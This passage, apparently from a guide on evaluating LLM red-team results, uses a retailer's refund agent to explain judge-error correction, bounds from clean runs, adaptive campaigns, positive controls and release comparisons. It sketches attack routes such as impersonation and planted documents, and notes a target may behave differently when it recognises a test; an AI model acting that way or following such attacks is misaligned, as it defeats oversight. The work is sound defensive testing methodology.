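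Some models don't offer a working temperature setting. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a check of this in which two identical requests produced the same correct answer, but the derivations differed and the amount of reasoning differed by about 13%. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, and its results show that stable totals can hide changes in individual results. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), its overall success rate stayed close to 96% in three runs of the same task, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements.

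These studies mostly measured wording, and two differently worded replies may contain the same decision. They don't show how often the refund agent's decision would change between runs of the same attack, which the retailer can only learn by repeating it. The retailer should run the repeats at the temperature customers get, because changing the temperature changes the system being tested. *Belief-State Engine* recommends comparing methods on the same day and fixing the model version where the provider allows it, which is good advice for repeats too.

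### How judge errors distort the count

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as hits, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. Suppose the retailer runs 400 probes and gets 12 hits from a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The raw success rate is 3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

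*true rate ≈ (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

This gives (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.01 / 0.88, which is about 1.1%. The expected counts, rounded to one decimal place, show what has happened:

| | Judge marks a hit | Judge marks no hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Attack failed | 7.9 | 387.5 | 395.5 |
| Total | 12 | 388 | 400 |

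About two-thirds of the hits are false, even though the judge correctly judges 98% of failed attacks. Failed attacks are so common that the 2% it misjudges outnumber the successful attacks. With this judge, the raw hit rate is too high when the true success rate is below about 17%, and too low when it is above that.

The correction is only as reliable as the estimate of the judge's accuracy. If the specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be zero, and at 99% it would be 2.2%. To measure specificity, people have to label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. Suppose the retailer's staff label 200 failed attacks and 50 successful ones, and the judge gets 4 of the failed attacks and 5 of the successful ones wrong. The 95% confidence interval from Lee and colleagues is then 0% to about 4.3%. Almost none of that uncertainty comes from the 50 successful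 attacks, so any further labelling should focus on failed ones.

The correction can do more harm than good when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.88 in the refund example. As the denominator approaches zero, small labelling errors become large errors in the result.

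The same judge can also grade one model well and another poorly. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers, this figure was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. If the retailer changes the agent's model, it should therefore label a new sample before reusing the old correction.

The correction estimates how many hits are false but not which ones. With only 12 hits, a person can read them all. The team can also check the payment records for all 400 probes, which costs almost nothing and would catch refunds that the judge missed. The correction is most useful when there are thousands of hits, or when the harm leaves no record that a program can check.

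### How accurate current judges are

Recent measurements suggest that 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would be very good. Gao compared four judges with human verdicts on the same 596 replies. People had judged about 45% of the replies harmful. The last column follows from Gao's figures and shows the success rate that each judge would have reported:

| Judge | Share of its hits that were real | Share of harmful replies it caught | Reported success rate |
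|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The first judge is a model trained to classify harmful replies. The others are small general-purpose models given a short, untuned instruction, and a current large model would probably do much better. Still, a team using the last judge would have reported 3% when the human figure was 45%.

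Gao suggests a simpler correction for the classifier, multiplying the reported success rate by the share of hits that are real (its precision). This works on similar data but can fail badly elsewhere. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless replies. If it did the same on a target where 1% of attacks succeed, only 6% of its hits would be real, not 83.5%. The retailer therefore can't take a judge's precision from a published benchmark and apply it to a well-defended agent.

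Erez and colleagues tested garak's judges, called detectors, most of which look for fixed words or patterns. The detectors and a language-model judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Across those 22 categories, the detectors were right 72% of the time and the language model 89%. These percentages are approximate because the correct answers came from another language model, which agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies.

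The detectors were still more accurate in four of the 22 categories. Replacing only the worst few raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% and added 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of them added $5.25 and was slightly less accurate than replacing 17. A majority vote among three language models was no better than the best one alone. The retailer would probably gain more from checking which kinds of attack its judge gets wrong than from paying for extra judges.

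garak can partly correct for these errors. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, its developers test detectors on replies labelled by people and by groups of language models. When a detector's sensitivity and specificity are available, garak uses them in calculating the confidence interval for the attack success rate. It does this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results, with repetition, and seeing how much the rate varies. By default, garak draws 10,000 samples, and it needs at least 30 results to calculate an interval.

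Garak treats detectors without accuracy figures as perfect. This would include a detector that the retailer wrote for its own refund policy, unless the retailer measured its accuracy. The interval would then cover only sampling variation, and the report could look precise even if most of the hits were false.

### What a deterministic test settles

A deterministic test needs no judge of this kind, because the program either refuses the refund or issues it. If the refund function checks the delivery date itself, regardless of what the model has written, a test can show that the function refuses a refund on a 90-day-old order. The result holds for any attack that ends in the same request, including ones nobody has invented yet.

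However, the test covers only the cases and code paths it runs. Suppose the refund function can issue refunds to the customer's card or as store credit, but a developer added the date check only to card refunds. A test that requests a late card refund will pass, while late refunds still go out as store credit. The test must also run the real permission code, because passing with a stand-in refund tool that always refuses doesn't show that the real tool would refuse.

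The developer has written the model's reply in advance, so the test also can't show how the model responds to a new attack, and it would pass even if the agent read out staff notes in production.

### Reading the two results together

| Deterministic test | Live run | Likely cause in the refund agent | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Hit | The code doesn't enforce the rule, and an attacker can get the model to break it | Switch off automatic refunds, fix the code, then repeat both tests |
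| Fails | No hit | The code doesn't enforce the rule, but these probes didn't get the model to break it | Fix the code before release, whatever the live result |
| Passes | Hit | A judge error, an untested code path, a difference in set-up, or harm in the agent's words | Check the payment records, then trace the refund or the statement to its source |
| Passes | No hit | Both defences held in the cases tested, or the live probes were too weak | Keep the tests, and record what each one covered |

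A clean live run is never a reason to dismiss a deterministic failure. The failed test shows that the code will issue a forbidden refund whenever the model requests one. The live run shows only that a limited number of probes didn't trigger such a request. Even without an attacker, the model could request one by mistake, for instance by misreading a delivery date.

Sometimes the test is wrong. If the retailer has extended its refund period to 45 days, a test that expects a refusal on day 40 should fail. The developer should then correct the test to match the policy, regardless of the live result.

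A live hit takes the most investigation when the deterministic test passes. The team should check the payment records first and, if they show a late refund, compare the real request with the one in the test. The real request may have used store credit, split one large refund into several small ones or reached an older version of the refund function. The staging copy may also have different settings from the build server. In each case, the live run found a fault that the deterministic test missed.

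If no money moved, the judge may be wrong, or the hit may be about what the agent wrote. A false promise of a refund can still harm the customer and may cause a dispute, but a stricter date check won't prevent it. The team would need to change the agent's instructions or add a check on outgoing messages.

When both results are good, the retailer has some evidence that each defence works, though how much the clean run adds depends on how many probes it sent and whether they could have detected the fault.

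### Turning a finding into a permanent test

Suppose the team confirms that an attacker can get late refunds as store credit. The conversation that led there may be long and strange, but the permanent test needs only the request that the model finally made:

```
order = delivered 90 days ago, price $80
model reply = request refund(order, $80, "store credit")

run the real refund code with this reply

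check: the code refused the request
check: the records show no payment or credit
```

The developer should run this test before fixing the code to make sure it fails, because a test that passes on the faulty version isn't testing the fault. After the fix, the test should pass and join the suite that runs on every change.

Nearby cases are worth adding at the same time. For the date rule, the developer could test orders delivered 30 and 31 days ago. The 30-day order should still get its refund, so testing it would catch a fix that refuses everyone. For the $100 limit, the developer could test $100.00, $100.01 and two refunds of $60 on the same order.

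When a fault depends on a sequence of steps, such as a planted document that leads the agent to look up the wrong customer, the developer can save the model's replies and the tool results and play them back in order. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that reusing saved responses would make runs of its own AI programs deterministic. The recording should contain no real customer data, and the developer may need to update it when the tools change.

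The playback tests whether the surrounding code would stop the action the fixed reply leads to. It no longer tests whether the document can mislead the model, since the model isn't running. If the code has no check that could stop the action, the developer should add one where possible. If that isn't possible, the attack has to remain a live probe, because a fixed reply can't show whether the model has improved.

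### Why replaying the old attack isn't enough

If the original attack still works when the team resends it after a fix, the fix has failed. The attack can also fail by chance, which is one reason a failed attempt doesn't prove that the fix worked. An attack with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row even if nothing has changed. At a 5% success rate, that chance is 77%.

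The fix may also be too narrow. Suppose the attacker claimed to be a store manager, and the developer added an instruction to ignore customers who claim to be managers. The old prompt stops working, but the next attacker can claim to be from the payment company. CAISI found that a newly developed attack can far outperform existing ones, so a defence that stops known prompts may do little against an attacker who adapts.

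The retailer should therefore replay the original attack several times and send new variants that the developer hasn't seen. An attacker model should also try for the same goal again, with at least as many target calls as it had when it found the fault. If the developer fixed the date check in the code, the deterministic test provides most of the assurance about late refunds, and the new probes can concentrate on ways around the check. If the only change was a new sentence in the agent's instructions, no deterministic test covers the fix, and the team should repeat the live probes whenever the model or the instructions change.

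## What a clean run shows

Suppose the retailer fixes the faults it confirmed and repeats the 250-probe run, and the judge marks no hits. The observed attack success rate is then 0%, but an agent that fails against one attack in 500 would also produce no hits in 250 probes about 60% of the time. The strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on how many independent attempts it contained and whether those attempts could have found a fault.

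### The highest hit rate that fits the result

If *p* is the chance that one probe produces a hit, the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent probes, the chance of no hits at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives a simpler approximation. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

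| Probes, none of them hits | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* | Exact bound as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 1 in 34 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | 1 in 174 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 1 in 334 |

The middle row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it as the main example and traces the method to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

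The 95% describes the method. Over many runs of a fixed size, the bound will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular agent's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, and it doesn't predict that the next run will be clean. If the true rate were 0.3%, another 1,000 probes would have a 95% chance of producing at least one hit, so an attacker with the retailer's budget could succeed even after the retailer's clean run.

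The bound still holds if the probes have different chances of success, but it then applies to their average. An average of 0.3% could mean that every attack works three times in 1,000, or that one attack in 100 works 30% of the time and the rest never do.

The team needs to fix the number of probes in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, warns that this kind of bound fails if the results influence when testing stops. For example, if the refund agent's true hit rate is 3%, a run of 100 probes has about a 5% chance of being clean, but a team that keeps starting new runs until one is clean has a 62% chance of succeeding within 20.

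The formula can also give the number of probes needed to reach a chosen bound. The retailer needs 299 clean probes to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%. At the pilot's average of 21 cents a probe, those runs would cost about $63 and $629.

Much smaller runs can still rule out a very weak system. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. Seven clean probes would likewise rule out, at 90% confidence, a refund agent that fails against a third of attacks.

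Some software reports a two-sided interval, which uses 0.025 in place of 0.05 and gives a higher upper limit. For 998 trials without a success, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives an upper limit of 0.300% one-sided and 0.369% two-sided, so a report should state which limit it uses.

### Why resampling gives an interval of zero

Garak uses the bootstrap by default to calculate intervals. When every result is a zero, the bootstrap can only draw samples of zeros, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% regardless of the number of probes. If garak treats the detector as perfect, this should happen even with 30 clean replies, the fewest for which it calculates an interval. The exact upper bound for 30 independent clean replies is 9.5%.

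Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, found this flaw in a pass rule they had set before their experiment. They altered a model's internal processing to correct certain mistakes, and tested whether this spoiled decisions the model already got right. On one model, it spoiled none of 211. The upper bound on the spoilage rate was 0% with the bootstrap and 1.41% with the exact method.

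Li and Li's rule required a bound on the failure rate of no more than 5%. They point out that a bootstrap bound could never fail this rule when no failures were observed, even on a handful of decisions. The exact bound also passed, but it could have failed, because it needs at least 59 trials to get below 5% with no failures, 93 with one, and 124 with two. A team that writes a release rule should name the exact bound in it.

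The textbook margin of error has the same problem, because it is calculated from the observed rate and is zero when that rate is zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did badly on small samples. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact method too cautious in general, but the choice hardly matters for a clean run. After 100 clean probes, the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 3.6% or 3.7% by all three methods.

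### What repeats add

At $0.05 a call, $50 buys 1,000 single-message probes. The retailer could send 1,000 different prompts once each, or 200 prompts five times each. Repeating a prompt usually reveals less than trying a new one, because an attack prompt that has just failed is more likely than average to fail again.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation within prompts. At 0, a repeat is as informative as a new prompt, and at 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first try. A standard formula converts the total into a rough number of independent probes:

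*effective probes ≈ total probes / (1 + (tries per prompt − 1) × correlation)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the second design has an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 333. By the 3/*n* shortcut, its upper bound would be 0.9% instead of 0.3%.

The figure of 333 is an approximation. The formula describes how correlation affects the variance of an average, and Kaur warns against putting its result into the exact bound, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the full count alongside one from a model that allows for correlation. In one such model, the beta-binomial, each prompt has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. For 200 prompts tried five times each with a correlation of 0.5, the upper bound under this model is about 0.65%.

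The team can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because identical results have no variation to measure. It has to be estimated from an earlier run that had hits, or from attacks on a weakened copy of the agent. Guessing is risky because the correlation can vary widely. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), by engineers at the job-search company Indeed, gives estimates from about 0 to 0.9 for language models answering maths and biology questions.

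Without a good estimate, the team can count each prompt as one trial. If none of the 200 prompts worked in five tries each, the upper bound on the share of prompts that work within five tries is 1.5%. *Mitigating Memorization* summarises repeated attacks this way, per item and at a stated number of attempts. garak also reports the share of prompts that succeeded at least once, labelled hit@5 when each prompt has five replies.

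Indeed's engineers show that the benefit of repeating prompts levels off. If results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited repeats of 200 prompts are worth no more than about 400 independent probes. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on new prompts, unless they are expensive to write.

The new prompts have to be really different from one another, though. In Kaur's example, a benchmark with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template is worth about 29% of its nominal size. If the retailer made 1,000 prompts by changing the names and order numbers in 40 templates, they would be equivalent to about 294 independent probes, fewer than in the design with repeats.

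In published results, the rate per prompt can also be confused with the rate per response. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per response can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

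### How far a clean run should change a judgement

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident the retailer should be after the run than before it, which an upper bound doesn't show. The ratio compares how probable the same result would be under two different hit rates. Kaur mainly compares a worrying rate with an acceptable rate half as high.

If a hit rate of 1% per probe is worrying and 0.5% is acceptable, an agent with the worrying rate has about a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 probes without a hit, and an agent with the acceptable rate has about a 7.4% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.07, so the clean run cuts the odds of the worrying rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the team had thought the two rates equally likely, it should now give the worrying one a probability of about 7%.

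With fault rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean run are 59% and 77%. A clean run is therefore 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate, and it lowers the team's probability for that rate only from 50% to 44%. Clean runs of a given size are less informative for rarer faults, because nearly every run would be clean anyway.

The table gives the number of independent probes that Kaur calculates for two worrying rates:

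| What the clean run should achieve | Worrying rate of 1% | Worrying rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 13,862 |
| Give an agent with that rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 92,097 |

At $0.05 a probe, cutting the odds to a tenth costs about $23 for a rate of 1% and $2,300 for a rate of 0.01%. Which row the retailer needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing a bad agent would be ten times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates seem equally likely beforehand, the retailer needs to cut the odds to a tenth under Kaur's rule.

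These rates are assumptions, and Kaur presents them as such. The retailer doesn't know its agent's hit rate, so it can only choose a rate that would worry it and calculate how many probes it would need. That number also depends on the gap between the worrying rate and the acceptable one. With a worrying rate of 1%, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 probes if the acceptable rate is half the worrying one, but 255 if it is a tenth.

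Kaur also calculates the worrying rate at which a clean run and a single hit are equally strong evidence. It is about 0.13% for 520 probes when the acceptable rate is half the worrying rate. Below 0.13%, a single hit shifts the odds more. At 0.1%, for example, one hit multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by 1.54, while a clean run multiplies them by 0.77. Above 0.13%, a clean run shifts the odds more. The crossing point falls as runs get larger, to about 0.0007% for 100,000 probes.

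At a worrying rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean run of 520 probes carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one hit. This doesn't show that a clean run can outweigh a hit, because both results favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%. An agent with a 1% rate should produce about five hits in 520 probes, and one with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so one hit is fewer than expected at either rate.

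All of this concerns how often attacks succeed. But unless someone has since changed the agent, a single confirmed late refund proves that it can be talked into granting them, however many clean probes follow.

### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

The calculations so far assume independent trials, but attempts aren't independent when an attack learns from the agent's replies. Suppose an attacker model tries to get a late refund and makes 100 target calls, rewriting its message after each refusal. If it starts with a bad idea and keeps refining it, all 100 messages may fail for the same reason. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, as does *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026), a study of controls on coding agents. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first.

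If the retailer runs one campaign of 100 calls for each of its 12 goals and none succeeds, it has made 1,200 calls. Treating those calls as independent would give an upper bound of 0.25%, while treating the campaigns as 12 independent trials gives 22%.

The two percentages measure different things. The 22% is an upper limit on the share of campaigns that succeed within 100 calls, and a campaign is a far tougher test than a single message. Dinu and Zeba add that campaigns with different budgets aren't comparable, so the result should include the number of calls. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by counting each adaptive message as a trial.

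### Testing the test with a positive control

The retailer's run may have been clean because the agent is strong or because the attacks were weak. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with trials that report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

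A positive control checks whether the testing was thorough. The team runs the same attacks, with the same judge and caps, against a system it knows to be vulnerable. If the attacks fail there too, the clean run on the real agent is inconclusive.

Kaur's example is a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a vulnerable system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A failure is therefore nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is vulnerable by 9. Two independent failures divide them by 81, and three by 729. A fixed set of prompts with hit rates of 0.1% against the vulnerable system and 0.05% against the acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean probes to match a single failed campaign.

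Suppose the attacks are weak and succeed against the vulnerable system only 12% of the time. An attack would then fail 88% of the time against the vulnerable system and 90% of the time against the acceptable one, so the team could learn almost nothing from a failed attack about which system it has.

A high success rate on the control isn't enough by itself. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures in a row provide less evidence than one failure in Kaur's first example. This could happen if the judge flags harmless replies. Interpreting a clean run therefore requires the attack success rate on an acceptable system as well as on a vulnerable one.

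Kaur's rates are illustrations, and the retailer would have to measure its own. If 18 of 20 campaigns succeed against the control, the estimated rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 99%. The rate against an acceptable system is harder to measure, because the team must already know that the system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit if there is no good estimate. If the team knows only that this rate is at most 50%, then with that limit and the 90% estimate, a failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of five instead of nine.

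The choice of control also matters. A copy of the agent with the refund rule deleted from its instructions may grant a late refund to anyone who asks. Success against that copy shows that the messages arrive and that the judge recognises a refund, but not that the attacks can find a subtle weakness. The version from before the fixes is a better control because its faults are realistic and the team has already confirmed them. Even so, Kaur warns that a control can make the attacks look more effective than they are if the real target behaves differently when it recognises a test.

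garak offers a partial substitute. According to garak's *Calibration*, it compares each target's scores with those of a reference group of recent models. If nearly all of them resist a certain attack, another clean result on it is unremarkable. But nobody has established that the reference models have the fault in question, and they don't have the retailer's instructions or tools, so the comparison isn't a true positive control.

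### Reporting the refund agent's result

The retailer's repeated run had 250 probes, but only the 110 that the team chose in advance belong in the bound, because the other 140 concentrated on four goals. Suppose that four of the 110 ended in errors, which leaves 106 and an upper bound of 2.8%. Suppose also that the same 110 probes produced five confirmed hits against the unfixed version.

An overstated report might read:

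> We attacked the refund agent 250 times and no attack succeeded. Its attack success rate is 0%, and it is secure against prompt injection.

The evidence supports this version:

We sent 250 probes, averaging four target calls each, to the staging copy of the fixed refund agent, and the judge marked no hits. Of the 110 probes chosen in advance, 106 gave a valid result. The one-sided 95% upper bound on their average hit rate is 2.8% for this mix of 12 goals and five kinds of attack. This bound assumes the probes are independent and should be somewhat higher if similar attacks tend to fail together. The same 110 probes produced five confirmed hits against the version before the fixes. The clean result does not cover other kinds of attack, longer campaigns or ordinary customer traffic.

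The 2.8% figure is an upper limit on how often attacks like these succeed. A manager may misread it as the share of refunds that are fraudulent, which would be wrong because most customers aren't attacking the agent. But an attacker can try more than once, and at a success rate of 2.8%, 25 independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success.

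## Comparing runs and deciding on a release

The retailer has attacked two versions of its refund agent with the same 110 probes. The old version produced five confirmed hits, and the fixed version produced none in 106 valid results. Before a manager approves a release based on that difference, the team has to check that both runs measured the same thing and that chance is unlikely to explain it.

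### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each estimate is reasonably accurate. In practice, the two runs need the same attack goals, definition of success, judge, number of attempts and way of combining the attempts. Red-teamers often compare rates that measure different things, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

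A published jailbreak study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older attack on 31%. The older attack got one reply per request. The new method drew 392 replies per request, eight from each of 49 model settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. With that many attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The two figures therefore can't show which attack is better.

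The same mistake is easy to make between releases. If an attack on the refund agent works 5% of the time, one attempt per goal gives a success rate of 5%. Counting a goal as reached if any of three attempts works gives about 14%. If the team switched from the first method to the second between releases, the agent would seem almost three times as vulnerable.

The goals also have to be real violations. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from another study and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A retailer's probe set would have the same problem if some of its "late" orders were still within the 30 days.

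Two runs scored by the same judge may not be comparable, even if the judge is equally accurate on both targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems, both of which fail against half of all attacks. If the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, it can report success rates of 46% and 60%. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% and 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

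Comparisons with published figures are even weaker. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and matched the original settings as closely as they could. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, and by as much as 20, so a retailer that beats a published rate by three points has learned very little.

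### What to freeze and record

Ideally, only the thing under test changes between two runs. If the retailer wants to know how a new model affects the agent, it should keep the instructions and tools the same until it has finished the comparison.

| Item | What to record | How an unnoticed change can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | Exact version, settings and date | The provider may update the model under the same name |
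| Instructions, filters and documents | Code version and a saved copy | A relaxed filter can make a new model look weaker |
| Tools | Version, permissions, and whether they are real or simulated | A simulated tool may accept requests that the real one refuses |
| Probe set | Version, exact text and order | Harder attacks raise the hit rate |
| Attacker model | Version, instructions and settings | A better attacker finds more faults in the same agent |
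| Judge | Version, grading instructions and examples | A stricter definition of failure raises the hit rate |
| Caps | Every limit on a probe and on the run | A lower cap can turn hits into misses |
| Stopping reasons | Number of probes completed, capped, errored and blocked | A run full of errors can look clean |

Some of these settings can change unintentionally. If the tester doesn't describe the agent's purpose, Promptfoo infers it from the agent's prompts and uses it to write the attacks, so editing those prompts could also change the next set of attacks. Promptfoo also lets testers add grading guidance that overrides the default criteria, so adding one sentence of guidance can change the success rate even if the agent stays the same.

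The team should save the result of every attempt, not just the total. Chouldechova and colleagues found when they tried to reanalyse earlier work that nobody can recalculate a rate on a different basis without detailed records. If the retailer replaces its judge, it can use the new one to regrade the saved conversations from the old run. At 1.4 cents each, regrading 250 conversations costs $3.50. If the attacker model or the caps have changed, the retailer can only compare the two versions by attacking the old one again, preferably on the same day as the new one.

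### Fixed and changing probe sets

Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* recommends rerunning the same test cases when comparing runs, because newly generated ones can hide a change in the agent or suggest one that didn't happen. It also recommends generating new attacks every week or month to keep up with current techniques. The retailer should report the two sets of results separately because they serve different purposes.

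The 110 probes chosen in advance can serve as the fixed set. The team can freeze the exact text of single-message attacks, but only the goal, opening instructions, attacker model and caps for adaptive attacks.

A fixed set of probes becomes less useful over time because developers fix the specific cases that hit. After a few releases, the agent may do well on the set without being much harder to attack. Keeping part of the set hidden from the developers slows this down. When the team replaces the set, it should run the old and new sets once against the same version to learn how much of the next change in the hit rate comes from the new probes.

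New attacks that succeed should go in a separate list of known attacks, not straight into the fixed set. The team would be choosing them because they had just worked, so their success rate would tend to fall in the next run even if nobody had changed the agent.

### Error rates of a zero-hit rule

A simple release rule might require zero hits in 100 probes. That is realistic for a live test, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 50 to 100 runs for adversarial tests. An agent with a true hit rate of 1% has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of passing. The chance that one of two successive runs passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 46%.

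| True hit rate | Chance of passing | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% | 46% |
| 3% | 5% | 9% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1% |

The rule stops agents that fail against 3% or more of attacks, but at failure rates around 1% or below, the result depends heavily on chance. If developers may rerun a failed test twice, an agent that fails against 1% of attacks passes about 75% of the time.

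If one hit were allowed, that agent would pass 74% of the time without any reruns, but an agent with a 3% hit rate would pass 19% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 probes, changing the threshold can't remove this trade-off.

A team can validly stop a run based on its results if it sets the stopping rule beforehand. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether agents have got worse, does this with a sequential test. Suppose the retailer accepts a 5% chance of failing an agent with a 1% hit rate and a 10% chance of passing one with a 5% hit rate. The agent then passes if the first 55 probes are all clean. Each hit adds about 40 clean probes to the number needed, and the agent fails if hits come too close together.

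### How many probes a comparison needs

Comparing two versions takes many more probes than ruling out a high hit rate in one version. Bhardwaj gives a standard formula for the number of independent probes per version:

*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). The last column uses the pilot's average cost of 21 cents per probe.

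| Change in the hit rate | Probes per version | Cost of testing both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 | $1,545 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,824 | $766 |
| 1% to 5% | 222 | $93 |
| 1% to 10% | 77 | $32 |

The formula is rough for the last two rows because the expected number of hits is small. Kaur gives the same figure of 3,679 for a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and calculates that a test with 520 prompts would detect that fall only 23% of the time. With 110 probes per version, the retailer can reliably detect only a large jump, from 1% to about 8%.

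Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce these numbers. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the two versions are equally strong, each change is as likely to be a new hit as a lost one. The test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the one observed would occur under that assumption.

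In the retailer's case, five results changed, assuming none of those five prompts was among the four errors. All five went from hit to no hit. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. This is fair evidence that the fixes work on these probes, but weaker evidence that they work on new attacks, because the developer had read those five conversations before writing the fixes.

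The saving from pairing depends on how many results change:

*pairs ≈ 6.18 × share of prompts that change / (difference in hit rates)²*

In the best case, every changed result is a fix. A fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% then changes 0.5% of the results, and the retailer needs about 1,240 pairs. (McNemar's exact test needs about 1,340.) If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, about 1.5% of the results change and the retailer needs about 3,685 pairs, so pairing doesn't reduce the sample size.

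Random changes between runs can cancel much of the saving. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, 1.3% of the individual results changed, although the overall score moved by only 0.02 points. If the retailer's results changed at that rate, it would need about 3,200 pairs. Attacks may behave differently from benchmark questions, so the retailer should measure its own rate by running the fixed set twice against one version, which costs about $46.

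Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions whose results rarely change. They cut one large benchmark almost in half this way and kept nearly 90% of the changes in one comparison. I wouldn't do this to a security test, because an attack that never works today may work after the next model update.

### Comparing release rules

Kaur recommends publishing the decision criteria before the release decision, which makes it harder to reinterpret a bad result afterwards. These are the main candidates:

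| Rule | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
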